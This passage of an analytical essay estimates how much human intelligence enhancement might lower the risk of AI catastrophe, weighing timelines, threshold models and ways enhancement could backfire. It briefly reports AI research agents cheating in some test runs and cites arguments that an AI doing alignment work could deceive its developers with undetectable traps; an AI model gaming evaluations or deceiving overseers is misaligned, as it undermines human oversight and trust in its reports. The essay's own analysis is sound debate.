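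Timelines in other 2026 forecasts are at least as short. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026). Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026).

The model can use these dates as stand-ins for the arrival of AGI, but the baseline risk has to be estimated separately because none of them is a forecast of catastrophe. Hassabis's date is for human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which need not include a wish or an ability to take control from people. Erdil expects full automation but does not expect it to kill everyone within the next few years.

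With the 20% baseline and the 30% chance that the plan works, Erdil's dates give the 11 basis points already calculated. Kokotajlo's rate, continued indefinitely, gives about 0.01 basis points, but he has not said that it would continue indefinitely, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. He warns that people will probably lose control unless AI companies slow down substantially. Christiano's one-in-three estimate also assumes that nobody slows down. Neither the warning nor the estimate includes the probability of a slowdown, and most of the value of enhancement in the 85/15 mixture depends on that probability.

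TsviBT seems to expect a later date than any of them. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he puts the odds of AGI turning against humanity at around 20% by 2050. Spread evenly, that is a hazard rate of a little under 1% a year, compared with 5% in his model. Rerunning the formula at the lower rate gives 286 basis points for a method that is ready in 10 years rather than 15. This rate is already a probability of catastrophe, so applying a baseline as well would be double counting. If the plan has a 30% chance of working, the 286 basis points fall to 86.

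Given his own dates, TsviBT can reasonably claim close to a percentage point. But the estimate requires the hazard rate for the 2070s and 2080s, when the plan would finish, and a forecast that stops at 2050 does not include it.

### What would have to hold AI back

GeneSmith, who advocates gene editing, is more pessimistic about timing than TsviBT. GeneSmith thinks it more than 90% likely that, if AI continues on its current path, AGI will arrive before gene-edited children grow up. GeneSmith therefore thinks gene editing becomes really important only if something diverts AI from that path, such as a major AI disaster or a war that destroys most of the world's chip factories, and considers such an event more likely than people usually assume. Kman, who works with GeneSmith on the subject, is less sure that superintelligence will come within 20 years and thinks somebody should be working on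 enhancement in case it doesn't.

GeneSmith's position is close to the 85/15 mixture, in which AGI has a 92% chance of arriving within 30 years and almost all the benefit of enhancement comes from the case where it doesn't. The mixture makes clearer than a single hazard rate what would have to happen for enhancement to matter.

It also depends on genetics research surviving the disaster. TsviBT's model assumes that the date of catastrophe and the progress of the plan are independent, but a world war would surely affect both. GeneSmith argues that a war would damage AI far more, because ordinary laboratories all over the world can do gene-editing research, the supply of chemicals is much less concentrated than the supply of chips, and genetics has no single target comparable to a hundred-billion-dollar data centre. That seems right about the research, but it is less clear that a country recovering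 from such a war would have IVF clinics, willing parents and two peaceful decades in which to educate the children.

A halt would also have to last a long time. Suppose nobody could build AGI for 20 years, starting today, and the hazard rate then returned to its former level. The gain from having the method in 10 years rather than 15 would rise from 183 basis points to 510 at a 5% rate. At a 20% rate it would rise from 0.2 basis points to 18, or to about one after the two corrections. Even a 20-year halt would end about 30 years before the average plan finished. If chipmakers could rebuild their factories within a decade, the war would do little for enhancement.

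In the model, enhancing adults would have the same effect as a 20-year halt, because there is no 20-year wait for children to grow up. An adult method ready in 10 years rather than 15 would also be worth 510 basis points at a 5% rate and 18 at 20%. On these figures, an adult method of equal strength is the better choice unless it takes 20 years longer to develop.

TsviBT thinks adult enhancement might well take decades. Geneticists can look for the variants that matter in people who are already alive, but nobody has comparable data on changing adult brains. A researcher might wait a year after an experiment for a result from one volunteer. TsviBT says in the *FAQ* that he would probably drop his current work to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but no such programme exists. His case for reprogenetics over adult enhancement therefore depends partly on how little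 money anyone is likely to spend on the latter.

### The share that belongs to one programme or donor

Five years is a large acceleration for an entire field. Even without people worried about AI, research on stem cells, DNA sequencing and IVF would continue, and companies would keep selling embryo selection. Mother Jones reports that Preventive, a start-up that hopes to edit embryos to prevent disease, launched in 2025 with $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The effect of a new programme is only how much sooner enhancement arrives than it would have through this existing work.

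TsviBT's *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* describes his organisation as a "tiny (2-person), largely unproven team". Neither member is a trained biologist or geneticist. The project mostly lacks the ability to speed up the large existing fields and has few plans to try. It also does little directly about the regulation that blocks much of reprogenetics.

Over short periods the gain is roughly proportional to the time saved, so bringing enhancement forward by a month is worth about a sixtieth of the five-year gain. At a 5% hazard rate, with both corrections, that is about 0.18 basis points. With the 85/15 mixture it is about 0.05. A donor whose money brought the whole field forward by a week would be responsible for roughly 0.04 basis points in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Whether that would be a good use of the money depends on what a basis point is worth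 and how much the week cost.

The credit assigned to individual donors must also add up to their combined effect. If a hundred donors together bring the field forward by five years, they share credit for 11 basis points. If each claimed all 11, their claims would total 1,100 basis points, more than half of the 20% baseline.

The best argument that a small donor could still matter is that so few people work on enhancement. TsviBT asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working on speeding up enhancement. The first people in a field can often do things that nobody else would have done for years, such as listing missing experiments or introducing scientists to funders. In the comments on his 2026 post, TsviBT says that the next dollar would do much more good supporting enhancement or a ban on AGI research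 than supporting alignment research, and acknowledges that this is controversial.

Being the third person in a field is an advantage only if a third person can speed up the work. Bootstrap Bio, which openly hoped to modify intelligence, has shut down for lack of funding, according to Mother Jones. That might mean that a few million dollars would have made a real difference, or that investors doubted the science. Even if few people work on enhancement, a small programme may save no time if the main obstacle is an unsolved problem in stem cell biology that well-funded laboratories are already working on for other reasons.

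## Do partial gains count if only a full solution prevents catastrophe?

A donor who brings enhancement forward by a week has saved nobody if AI kills everyone anyway. Several leading advocates of enhancement talk about AI risk in this all-or-nothing way, and they have a serious argument for it.

A malaria vaccine that prevents half of all infections saves many lives, but a half-finished method for aligning a superintelligent AI may save none. A partly aligned system could still take control, and its first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI researchers with alchemists, who thought they were learning to turn lead into gold and were reliably wrong. The world survived the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect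 it to survive the same mistakes about superintelligence.

Progress on such a problem can also be smaller than it looks. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt points out that nearly all of the difficulty may lie in one sub-question, so answering the others hardly helps. Enhanced researchers could work productively on alignment for ten years without making progress on the question that matters.

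### Playing to your outs

TsviBT's advice to "play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them is coming, however unlikely that is, than to make small gains that only delay the loss. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* applied the idea to AI in 2022.

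In the *FAQ*, TsviBT warns against "incremental tractable gains that don't actually increase the chances of overall success". He considers strong intelligence enhancement a possible path to success, but not trying to solve alignment quickly with today's researchers. He compares that to asking the Ancient Greeks to reach the moon, perhaps in only 15 years.

The same *FAQ* counts the benefits of earlier enhancement in percentage points and calls a single point very valuable. This is compatible with the passage above, even though that passage sounds like the decisive framing. Suppose a card player has one out, a card that would win the game, among 40 unseen cards. The chance of drawing it next turn is 2.5%, and a second out would raise the chance of drawing a winning card to 5%. The player would still probably lose, but the second out is well worth having. TsviBT is warning against progress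 that doesn't change the chance of winning, so the warning doesn't apply to a small increase in that chance.

Several readers of the 2022 essay objected that Magic players know what is in their deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. One added that the next few turns might be less devastating than the player fears, in which case ordinary good moves are better than a desperate plan. Alignment might likewise be only moderately hard, and modest improvements in ordinary research would then be worth more than a plan that relies on geniuses who arrive in the 2050s.

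### Enhancement with and without a pause

Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement is not a plan that can run alongside AI development. They think even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't design an aligned superintelligence quickly under the pressure of an arms race. They hope that a large number of enhanced researchers could do it in years or decades, so they think the AI companies have to shut down first. They consider enhancement the most promising of many possible strategies after a shutdown, but they are very uncertain whether it would work.

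If they are right, enhancement and a pause together reduce the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 80% with neither, 79% with enhancement alone, 70% with a pause alone and 50% with both.

| Measure assumed first | Credit to the pause | Credit to enhancement | Total fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points |
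| Enhancement | 29 points | 1 point | 30 points |

Enhancement gets credit for 20 percentage points if it is counted before the pause, but only one if it is counted after. Both figures are correct answers to different questions, but if supporters of enhancement claim 20 points and campaigners for a pause claim 29, their claims add up to 49 when the risk has fallen by only 30.

Someone deciding today whether to fund enhancement doesn't know whether there will be a pause, so they should weight the two figures by the probability of one. With a 10% chance of a pause, enhancement is worth 2.9 points (10% of 20 plus 90% of 1). With a 50% chance, it is worth 10.5. So a person can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that enhancement is nearly useless during a race and still estimate its marginal value as an ordinary expected value.

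By the same numbers, campaigners for a pause have a reason to care about enhancement. Raising the chance of a pause by one percentage point lowers the risk by 10 basis points if nobody is working on enhancement, and by 29 if an enhancement programme is under way. *Why would making humans smarter help?* suggests that people who disagree about enhancement can cooperate on a shutdown and argue about the rest later. That is politically sensible, but if the programme starts only after the argument is settled, two decades of the pause will pass before anyone benefits.

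### Nobody knows where the threshold is

An extra can of petrol is worth taking on a drive across a desert of unknown width, even though getting only nine tenths of the way is no use, because the extra petrol might be enough to reach the far side.

Cotton-Barratt's essay for the Global Priorities Project models a problem of this kind. The problem has a difficulty D, and people solve it completely once they have spent D resources on it and not at all before then. Success therefore jumps from zero to one at D. But nobody knows D in advance, so the probability of success, as estimated beforehand, rises smoothly with the resources spent.

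When people are unsure of the difficulty even to within a factor of ten, Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale, between the lowest plausible difficulty *x* and the highest *y*. The chance that a total effort of *z* is enough is then

P(success) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Within this range, every doubling of effort adds the same amount to the probability. If the range covers four orders of magnitude, *y* is 10,000 times *x*, and 10% more effective effort adds

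ln(1.1) / ln(10,000) = 0.0953 / 9.21 = 0.0103

or about 103 basis points. In this model half a solution is worthless, and a tenth more effort still has about a one in a hundred chance of making the difference between failure and success.

"Effort" here must mean all the useful work that people do before AGI arrives, so 10% more is a lot of extra work. As before, the figure must also be multiplied by the baseline risk and by the chance that the problem is solvable. If each is 50%, the 103 basis points fall to 26. Past failures raise the figure because they rule out the easiest possibilities. If researchers have already covered half of the range without success, the same extra effort adds 207 basis points before these corrections.

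The model can also fail altogether when success is not yet plausible. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt adds a factor for this and gives sending people to other stars as an example. TsviBT's Greeks were in the same position, since 10% more shipbuilders would not have brought them any closer to the moon. If all the work anyone could do before AGI falls short of the lowest plausible difficulty, adding 10% to it achieves nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares believe roughly this about a race.

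To get a value of exactly zero, though, they would have to be certain that the available effort falls outside the plausible range. Someone who gives a one in four chance that it falls within that range still gets a quarter of the 103 basis points, or about 26. Success does have a threshold, as the decisive framing assumes, but confidence about where that threshold lies is harder to justify.

### The logistic success curve

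Yudkowsky has another objection to counting in percentage points. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue he wrote in 2017, is about a company that plans to send trading drones to poor countries and whose head doesn't take security seriously. Amber, an investor, argues that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral, a security expert, replies that nobody can expect to add ten points to such a project by working harder.

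Coral explains that the odds against success might start at 1,000,000 to 1. With a lot of tact, Amber and Coral might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. That raises the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, and both round to zero. A project that starts with a 15% chance is much more promising, because similar work might raise it to 30% or even 80%.

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If each step of progress multiplies these odds by the same factor, the probability of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

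Yudkowsky later applied this to the survival of humanity. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (recounted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds adds one unit of dignity, however low the odds were before.

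| Chance of survival before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 818 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1,667 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 474 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 50 |

The log-odds measure counts every row as an equal gain. This may help people close to despair tell better projects from worse ones, since any two projects look equally pointless when both leave the chance at "0%". But it doesn't measure how much a project is worth. Doubling the odds adds over a thousand times as much to the chance of saving the world when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 0.01%.

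Few people can be sure which row applies. Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident that the chance of survival is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 50%. Doubling the odds in both cases raises the chance of survival by an average of 168 basis points, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the pessimist is wrong.

Some prominent pessimists put the chance of survival high enough that doubling the odds would raise it substantially. Soares's estimate of a 77% risk by 2070 implies a 23% chance of survival, and doubling the odds would add 1,440 basis points. TsviBT's estimate of a 20% risk by 2050 implies an 80% chance, and doubling the odds would add 889.

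Whether enhancement could double the odds is a separate question. The two models also differ on how much extra effort helps. If the odds rise in proportion to effort, 10% more effort adds 238 basis points when the chance of survival is 50%, 10 when it is 1%, and 0.1 when it is 0.01%. If difficulty is spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, the same effort adds 103 basis points anywhere within that range. The two estimates differ by the largest factor for people who think the situation is almost hopeless, and the difference depends on how sure they are that the threshold is far off.

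### A few exceptional minds or many able ones

Both models treat effort as a single quantity, as if ten good researchers could replace one great one. Advocates of enhancement disagree about whether they could. Kman guesses that the highest intelligence anyone reaches matters much more than the number of geniuses, because somebody has to understand how to steer a superintelligence and nobody knows how to verify a proposed solution. Kman thinks adding more people helps little on problems like that.

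In a discussion with TsviBT, one commenter went further and suggested that a single person seven standard deviations above the mean would probably be enough to put humanity on a path to success, if AGI is as far off as TsviBT expects. The commenter's example was general relativity, which Einstein found perhaps three times faster than other physicists would have. The commenter thought a Manhattan Project for relativity wouldn't have helped, because few physicists understood the theory even after Einstein published it.

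TsviBT agrees that peak ability is very important but wants "lots of lottery tickets", meaning many enhanced people. One person's attention and capacity for work are limited, and a supergenius might prefer to work on something else. The *FAQ* adds that wisdom, sanity, creativity and philosophical insight are probably harder to enhance than intelligence. If progress needs those traits too, some enhanced people will have to have them by chance, which is more likely if there are many of them.

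If each enhanced person independently had a 1% chance of being both able and willing to solve alignment, ten of them would have a 9.6% chance between them and a hundred would have 63%. But their chances are not independent, because if alignment is too hard for anyone at a given level of ability, all hundred people at that level will fail, and only greater ability will help.

The disagreement matters a good deal for the modest enhancement that parents can buy now. Suppose embryo selection raises a child's expected IQ by 6 points and leaves the spread unchanged. On a bell curve, about 159 in a million such children would have an IQ above 160, instead of 32. If alignment research needs many people of roughly that ability, a small average gain could be quite useful once enough parents want it.

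If the work needs someone seven standard deviations above the mean, the same 6 points do almost nothing. They multiply a given person's chance of reaching that level by about 16, but only from roughly 1 in 800 billion to 1 in 50 billion, and a bell curve is unreliable that far out. People who think only the peak matters therefore have a good reason to ignore the products on sale, but that reason comes from their view of what the work requires and doesn't follow from catastrophe being all-or-nothing.

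A high IQ also wouldn't guarantee the right kind of thinking. In Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI, Coral says that the talent for anticipating how a system will fail seems separate from general intelligence, and that no level of genius guarantees even the ordinary version of it. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't, but this is a guess because no such people have ever existed.

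### If AI does the research instead

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

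The proof weakens TsviBT's argument that AI is still poor at producing new concepts, but doesn't refute it, because a very able human guided the work. There seems to be little reason to wait until 2047 for a cleverer mathematician if Claude is available now.

AI systems are already doing some alignment research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI systems try to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery, in small language models. Each system proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea.

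The humans submitted ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. Starting the AI researchers from human ideas didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts. They also caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of the AI runs.

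Cheap AI labour would make enhanced people's contribution smaller. If difficulty is again spread over four orders of magnitude and enhancement doubles the useful work humans do, then total effort doubles when humans do all the work, and the chance of success rises by 753 basis points. When AI does 90% of the work, total effort rises by only 10%, and the gain is the same 103 basis points as before. When AI does 99%, the gain is about 11 basis points.

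This calculation assumes that people can rely on what the AI produces. They can rely on the Riemann proof without understanding it. This matters because Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. Work on the faults that Chen and colleagues studied was suitable for automation because researchers could already measure them. But no proof checker exists for the claim that a new superintelligence will not turn on its makers.

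Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could be disastrous even if the AIs doing it are not trying to sabotage anything. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments on weak models implies about a stronger one. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers removes only the errors they notice. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand favourable studies may be little stronger as evidence than one.

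Physicists believed for decades that an aether carried light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how science normally recovers from bad judgement. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a misaligned AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that an AI capable of solving alignment would have to understand minds so well that it would already be dangerous and able to deceive. They also argue that researchers could not tell its honest solutions from traps. If the AI kept revising a plan until its developers found no more flaws, that might only mean the plan had become too complicated for them to follow.

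If they are right that human judgement is the bottleneck, more AI research would add little, and doubling the amount of good human judgement would again be worth something like 753 basis points instead of 11. The value of enhanced researchers could therefore differ by a factor of about 70 depending on whether people can trust AI with alignment. Most disputes about genetics would make a smaller difference.

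The opposing view is that trust can be built in stages. *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes first making AI agents comparable to the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then asking them to align more powerful systems. If that works, it will probably work long before any child born today has finished a doctorate. Somebody must still judge correctly that the first agents deserve trust, but those agents would have roughly human ability, which makes them easier to test than a superintelligence.

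Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced humans partly because humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic social motives as everyone else. Beren Millidge disputes this in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), where he considers people with IQs of 300 or more and describes them as effectively a successor species. He denies that humans and their enhanced descendants have special access to human values that AI must lack. His objection is weaker for the modest, gradual enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares say they want than for IQs of 300, and much weaker still for a gain of 6 points.

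## Could enhancement raise the risk instead?

An enhanced child might make an AI catastrophe more likely just by growing up to be a brilliant engineer at an AI company, without turning against humanity.

The decisive framing can't account for enhancement raising the risk. It estimates the chance that enhancement prevents a catastrophe, which can't fall below zero, so the worst possible result is wasted effort. In the marginal framing, the effect is negative if enhanced people do more to cause a catastrophe than to prevent it. This is the biggest difference between the two framings, because a harmful effect changes whether anyone should want the programme, while correcting for the baseline or for partial help changes only the size of the estimate.

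The estimated benefit of having a strong method five years earlier is 11 basis points. This assumes a 30% chance of lowering the risk by about 37 basis points and no harm in the other 70% of cases. If the programme also had a 30% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit would be zero.

How much enhancement could raise the risk of catastrophe depends on how high the risk already is. Suppose enhancement is equally likely to double the odds of catastrophe or to halve them. If the risk starts at 5%, it becomes either 9.5% or 2.6%, an average rise of about 1.0 percentage point. If it starts at 90%, it becomes either 94.7% or 81.8%, an average fall of about 1.7 points. People who are already pessimistic about AI see less room for enhancement to raise the risk, which may partly explain why they are its most enthusiastic supporters.

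### Who gains most from extra intelligence?

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists many ways enhancement could backfire. TsviBT, who supports enhancement, wrote it to test his own position. He thinks many of the arguments are wrong or misleading as stated, but some seriously worry him. He assumes enhancement would be open to everyone, since limiting it to good people would be unfair and probably impossible. His rough test is whether enhancement would speed up dangerous activities more than protective ones.

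He expects it to help exploratory AI research especially, because that work mainly needs difficult new ideas. Such research is also hard to regulate, since a few people can do it on ordinary computers. Large-scale development depends more on money and chips, but it offers high pay and prestige. Today's engineers have joined AI companies despite loud warnings, and enhanced children might well do the same.

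Even if most enhanced researchers went into AI development, the balance could still shift towards safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people develop AI and 3,000 work on alignment. If 900 of the first 1,000 enhanced researchers joined the developers and the other 100 worked on alignment, the number of developers would grow by 0.9% and the number of alignment researchers by 3.3%.

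That helps only if the extra people are useful to alignment research, and TsviBT gives several reasons why they might not be. AI developers can run many experiments, see quickly what works and combine one new idea with many old ones, so large numbers of people can work in parallel. He thinks most of the important problems in alignment will appear only in actual AGI. New ideas in alignment often just rule out possible solutions, and a researcher has to understand most of these constraints before doing anything useful. The work also takes patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own reasoning, which a higher IQ may not bring. He probably overstates the difference between the two fields, because the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested made quick progress on alignment faults they could measure.

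If alignment research is behind AGI research, speeding up both equally would not let alignment finish first. Suppose AGI needs another 30 years of research and alignment needs 40. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 15 years and alignment would still take 20. Lawmakers would also have half as long to act before AGI arrived. For alignment to finish first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research by a factor more than 1.33 times the factor for AGI research.

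TsviBT also suggests that alignment benefits mainly from extremely intelligent people, while AI development can also use moderately clever people. If so, a large enhancement might lower the risk while a small one raises it. The 6 IQ points that embryo selection might add could then be slightly harmful, even if a gain of seven standard deviations would be very helpful. Weak methods reach the market first, so a programme could raise the risk for years before stronger methods lowered it.

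### Regulation and social conflict

Passing a law against dangerous AI research takes a lot of explaining and negotiating, and people need time to absorb the danger. If the enhancement is genetic, most of the adults doing this work will be unenhanced. TsviBT worries that AI researchers could get so far ahead that regulation stops working, much as governments struggle to control tax evasion and film piracy.

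TsviBT argues in his earlier essay that if enhancement is widely available, it also makes the majority better at restraining the few who would risk everyone's lives. But even embryo selection is still too expensive for most parents.

Enhancement could also set groups against each other. In the discussion of TsviBT's 2026 post, titotal imagined Bulgarians adopting enhancement and Romanians banning it, and predicted that the Bulgarians would treat the Romanians as inferiors. TsviBT replied that enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct class, though he had not investigated this worry. A bitter dispute over enhancement could use up the attention and goodwill that governments need for an agreement on AI. A country without enhancement might also rush to build AGI before its rival's enhanced children grew up.

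These harms could start decades before the main benefits. In the 85/15 mixture of fast and slow AI progress, earlier enhancement lowered the risk by 3.2 basis points after both corrections, with nearly all of the reduction coming from the slow case. If the political reaction raised the risk by only 4 basis points in the fast case, the expected increase would be 3.4 basis points, more than the entire benefit. A field seeking a few million dollars in grants is unlikely to start an arms race, but the danger would grow if the technology began to work.

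### Ability without wisdom

TsviBT compares enhancement that raises IQ without raising wisdom to suddenly giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult without the self-control. The child could do terrible damage, but would not be very dangerous with both. Geneticists can look for variants linked to IQ because IQ is fairly easy to measure, but there is no comparable test for wisdom.

The people involved might also be unusually reckless. Parents who use a controversial technology early may be more willing than most to ignore warnings, and their children may take after them. A close-knit group of enhanced people could also become overconfident and make the same mistakes.

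One commenter on the post argued that the ability to see which problems matter and act on them has little to do with IQ, so enhancement could create harder problems without producing people who deal with them. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Ten years ago they might not have heard of the risk, but the commenter thought this no longer explained their inaction.

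Another participant pointed out that the figure of 11 million assumes a worldwide average IQ of 100, which is too high. The participant's revised figures come to roughly six or seven million, which hardly affects the argument. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a more substantial reply, that this kind of competence requires both high intelligence and other rare traits. A higher IQ would still help people who have those traits, but it is a poor substitute for them.

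We can learn little from the number of people who ignore the risk by itself, because almost everybody ignores it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of 3,000 alignment researchers have an IQ above 145. About one in 23,000 of the seven million people at that level would then work on alignment, compared with one in three million of everyone else, which would make them about 130 times more likely to do so. They are presumably also much more likely to build AI. For enhancement, it matters which of these two ratios is larger, but nobody in the discussion compares them.

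### More people able to cause mass harm

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement is a danger to humanity because science keeps making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and making people more intelligent would speed this up. *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* describes the worry that one person may soon be able to do what once took a huge coordinated effort. Persson and Savulescu see this as a reason against cognitive enhancement unless it comes with extensive moral enhancement, which they later argued should be compulsory. They grant that there are also reasons for cognitive enhancement and do not try to decide which side is stronger.

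The danger is that having more highly intelligent people, which is what supporters want, would also mean having more people able to cause a catastrophe. An average gain of 6 points would multiply the number of people with IQs above 160 by about five. Suppose only people at that level could design a weapon that kills everyone, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does it would be 1% with 1,000 such people and 4.9% with 5,000. There would also be five times as many people at that level to work on defences, but those defences would have to stop every attack.

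This argument has weakened in one respect since 2008. By the time enhanced children grow up, AI may give expert help to anyone who wants to build a weapon, so human intelligence would no longer be the main limit on building one.

Gordon and Ragonese make a different objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back the development of moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu consider urgent. In the comments on the 2026 post, Riccardo Zucco suggested offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept a moral upgrade, though he admitted that somebody would have to define moral improvement.

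Estimates of AI risk don't include plagues that people design without AI. Enhancement could lower the risk from AI by 10 basis points, raise the risk from biological weapons by 15, and leave humanity in more danger overall.

### Would a less intelligent humanity be safer?

When researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, most people seemed to prefer whatever they already had. One group had much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of that group chose to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% preferred their unreliable service and under 6% wanted the better one.

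Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that the same bias lies behind much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement. Their reversal test, which TsviBT borrows, applies to anyone who thinks that raising and lowering intelligence would both be bad. Such a person is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few levels are local optima, so they need to explain why this one would be.

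Bostrom and Ord add a second test. Suppose a poison in the water slightly damages everybody's brain, and doctors use a permanent enhancement to cancel the effect. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. They argue that it would then be strange to refuse the enhancement if there had never been any poison.

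Both tests only shift the burden of proof to opponents, who can sometimes meet it. Opponents of making everyone four inches taller, for example, could argue that it would bring no obvious benefit and would mean redesigning clothes, buildings and vehicles. Bostrom and Ord concede that the reversal test is less definite for very large changes. This matters for TsviBT's goal of adding 105 IQ points, since risk could fall over the first 20 points and rise over the next 80.

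The tests are weaker when applied only to AI risk. Bostrom and Ord consider all the consequences of intelligence, including cures for disease and relief from poverty. TsviBT asks only whether a less intelligent humanity would face less existential risk, and answers no. But a less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to build AGI, or never build it. Someone who believes this passes the test, because they aren't claiming that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum.

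Lead is a poison that lowers IQ, and hardly anyone would leave it in paint to delay AGI. Removing it is clearly good for other reasons, whatever its effect on AI risk.

TsviBT mentions another way to pass the test. Institutions that control dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in intelligence in either direction could disrupt them. Bostrom and Ord would call this a transition cost, and they point out that such costs come only once, while the benefits of enhancement are permanent. That reply works for a disruption like changing the school curriculum, but it fails if the disruption raises the chance of extinction, because there may be nobody left to enjoy the benefits.

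### Ideas and motives

TsviBT's central argument for a net benefit is that safe AGI takes more understanding than dangerous AGI. But this doesn't show that extra intelligence would help work on safe AGI more than work on dangerous AGI. Similarly, a school whose pupils are furthest behind may need extra teachers the most and still improve the least with each one.

The argument is strongest if AI developers already have most of the ideas they need, because enhanced people could then add little to the danger. But then AGI will probably arrive before the children grow up. Enhancement has time to work only if something delays AGI for decades. Enhanced researchers may have fairly few opportunities to do harm if the delay comes from a well-enforced ban, but if it comes from a shortage of ideas, they might end the shortage. In the model behind the 11 basis points, enhancement has no effect on how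 soon the catastrophe comes, so the estimate leaves out this possibility.

TsviBT's other hope is that a world with plenty of human geniuses would have less reason to build AGI. David T, another reader of his 2026 post, doubted this, writing that people build AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to arrive much sooner and to be cheaper, more controllable and better at solving problems than the cleverest humans. Zucco also thought society was unlikely to give up AGI if it could get there first. TsviBT replied that he wasn't confident "in any direction". He still thinks the prospect of human geniuses would help answer people who oppose a global ban because AI could cure cancer. That seems plausible, though people who are ill now may not want to wait until the 2050s for human researchers to find a cure.

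### A net benefit of two basis points

Suppose, with invented numbers, that enhancement has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of AI catastrophe by 30 basis points and a 40% chance of raising it by 40. The expected reduction is

0.60 × 30 − 0.40 × 40 = 18 − 16 = 2 basis points

The effect breaks even when the chance of helping is 40 / (30 + 40), or about 57%.

| Chance that enhancement helps | Expected reduction in risk, in basis points |
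|---|---|
| 50% | −5 |
| 55% | −1.5 |
| 57% | −0.1 |
| 60% | 2 |
| 65% | 5.5 |
| 70% | 9 |

Nobody can reliably tell a 60% chance from a 57% chance on a question like this. Using the same argument, Carlsmith estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5% and Soares at about 77%. The sizes of the effects are just as uncertain, and the net benefit would disappear if the possible harm were 45 basis points instead of 40.

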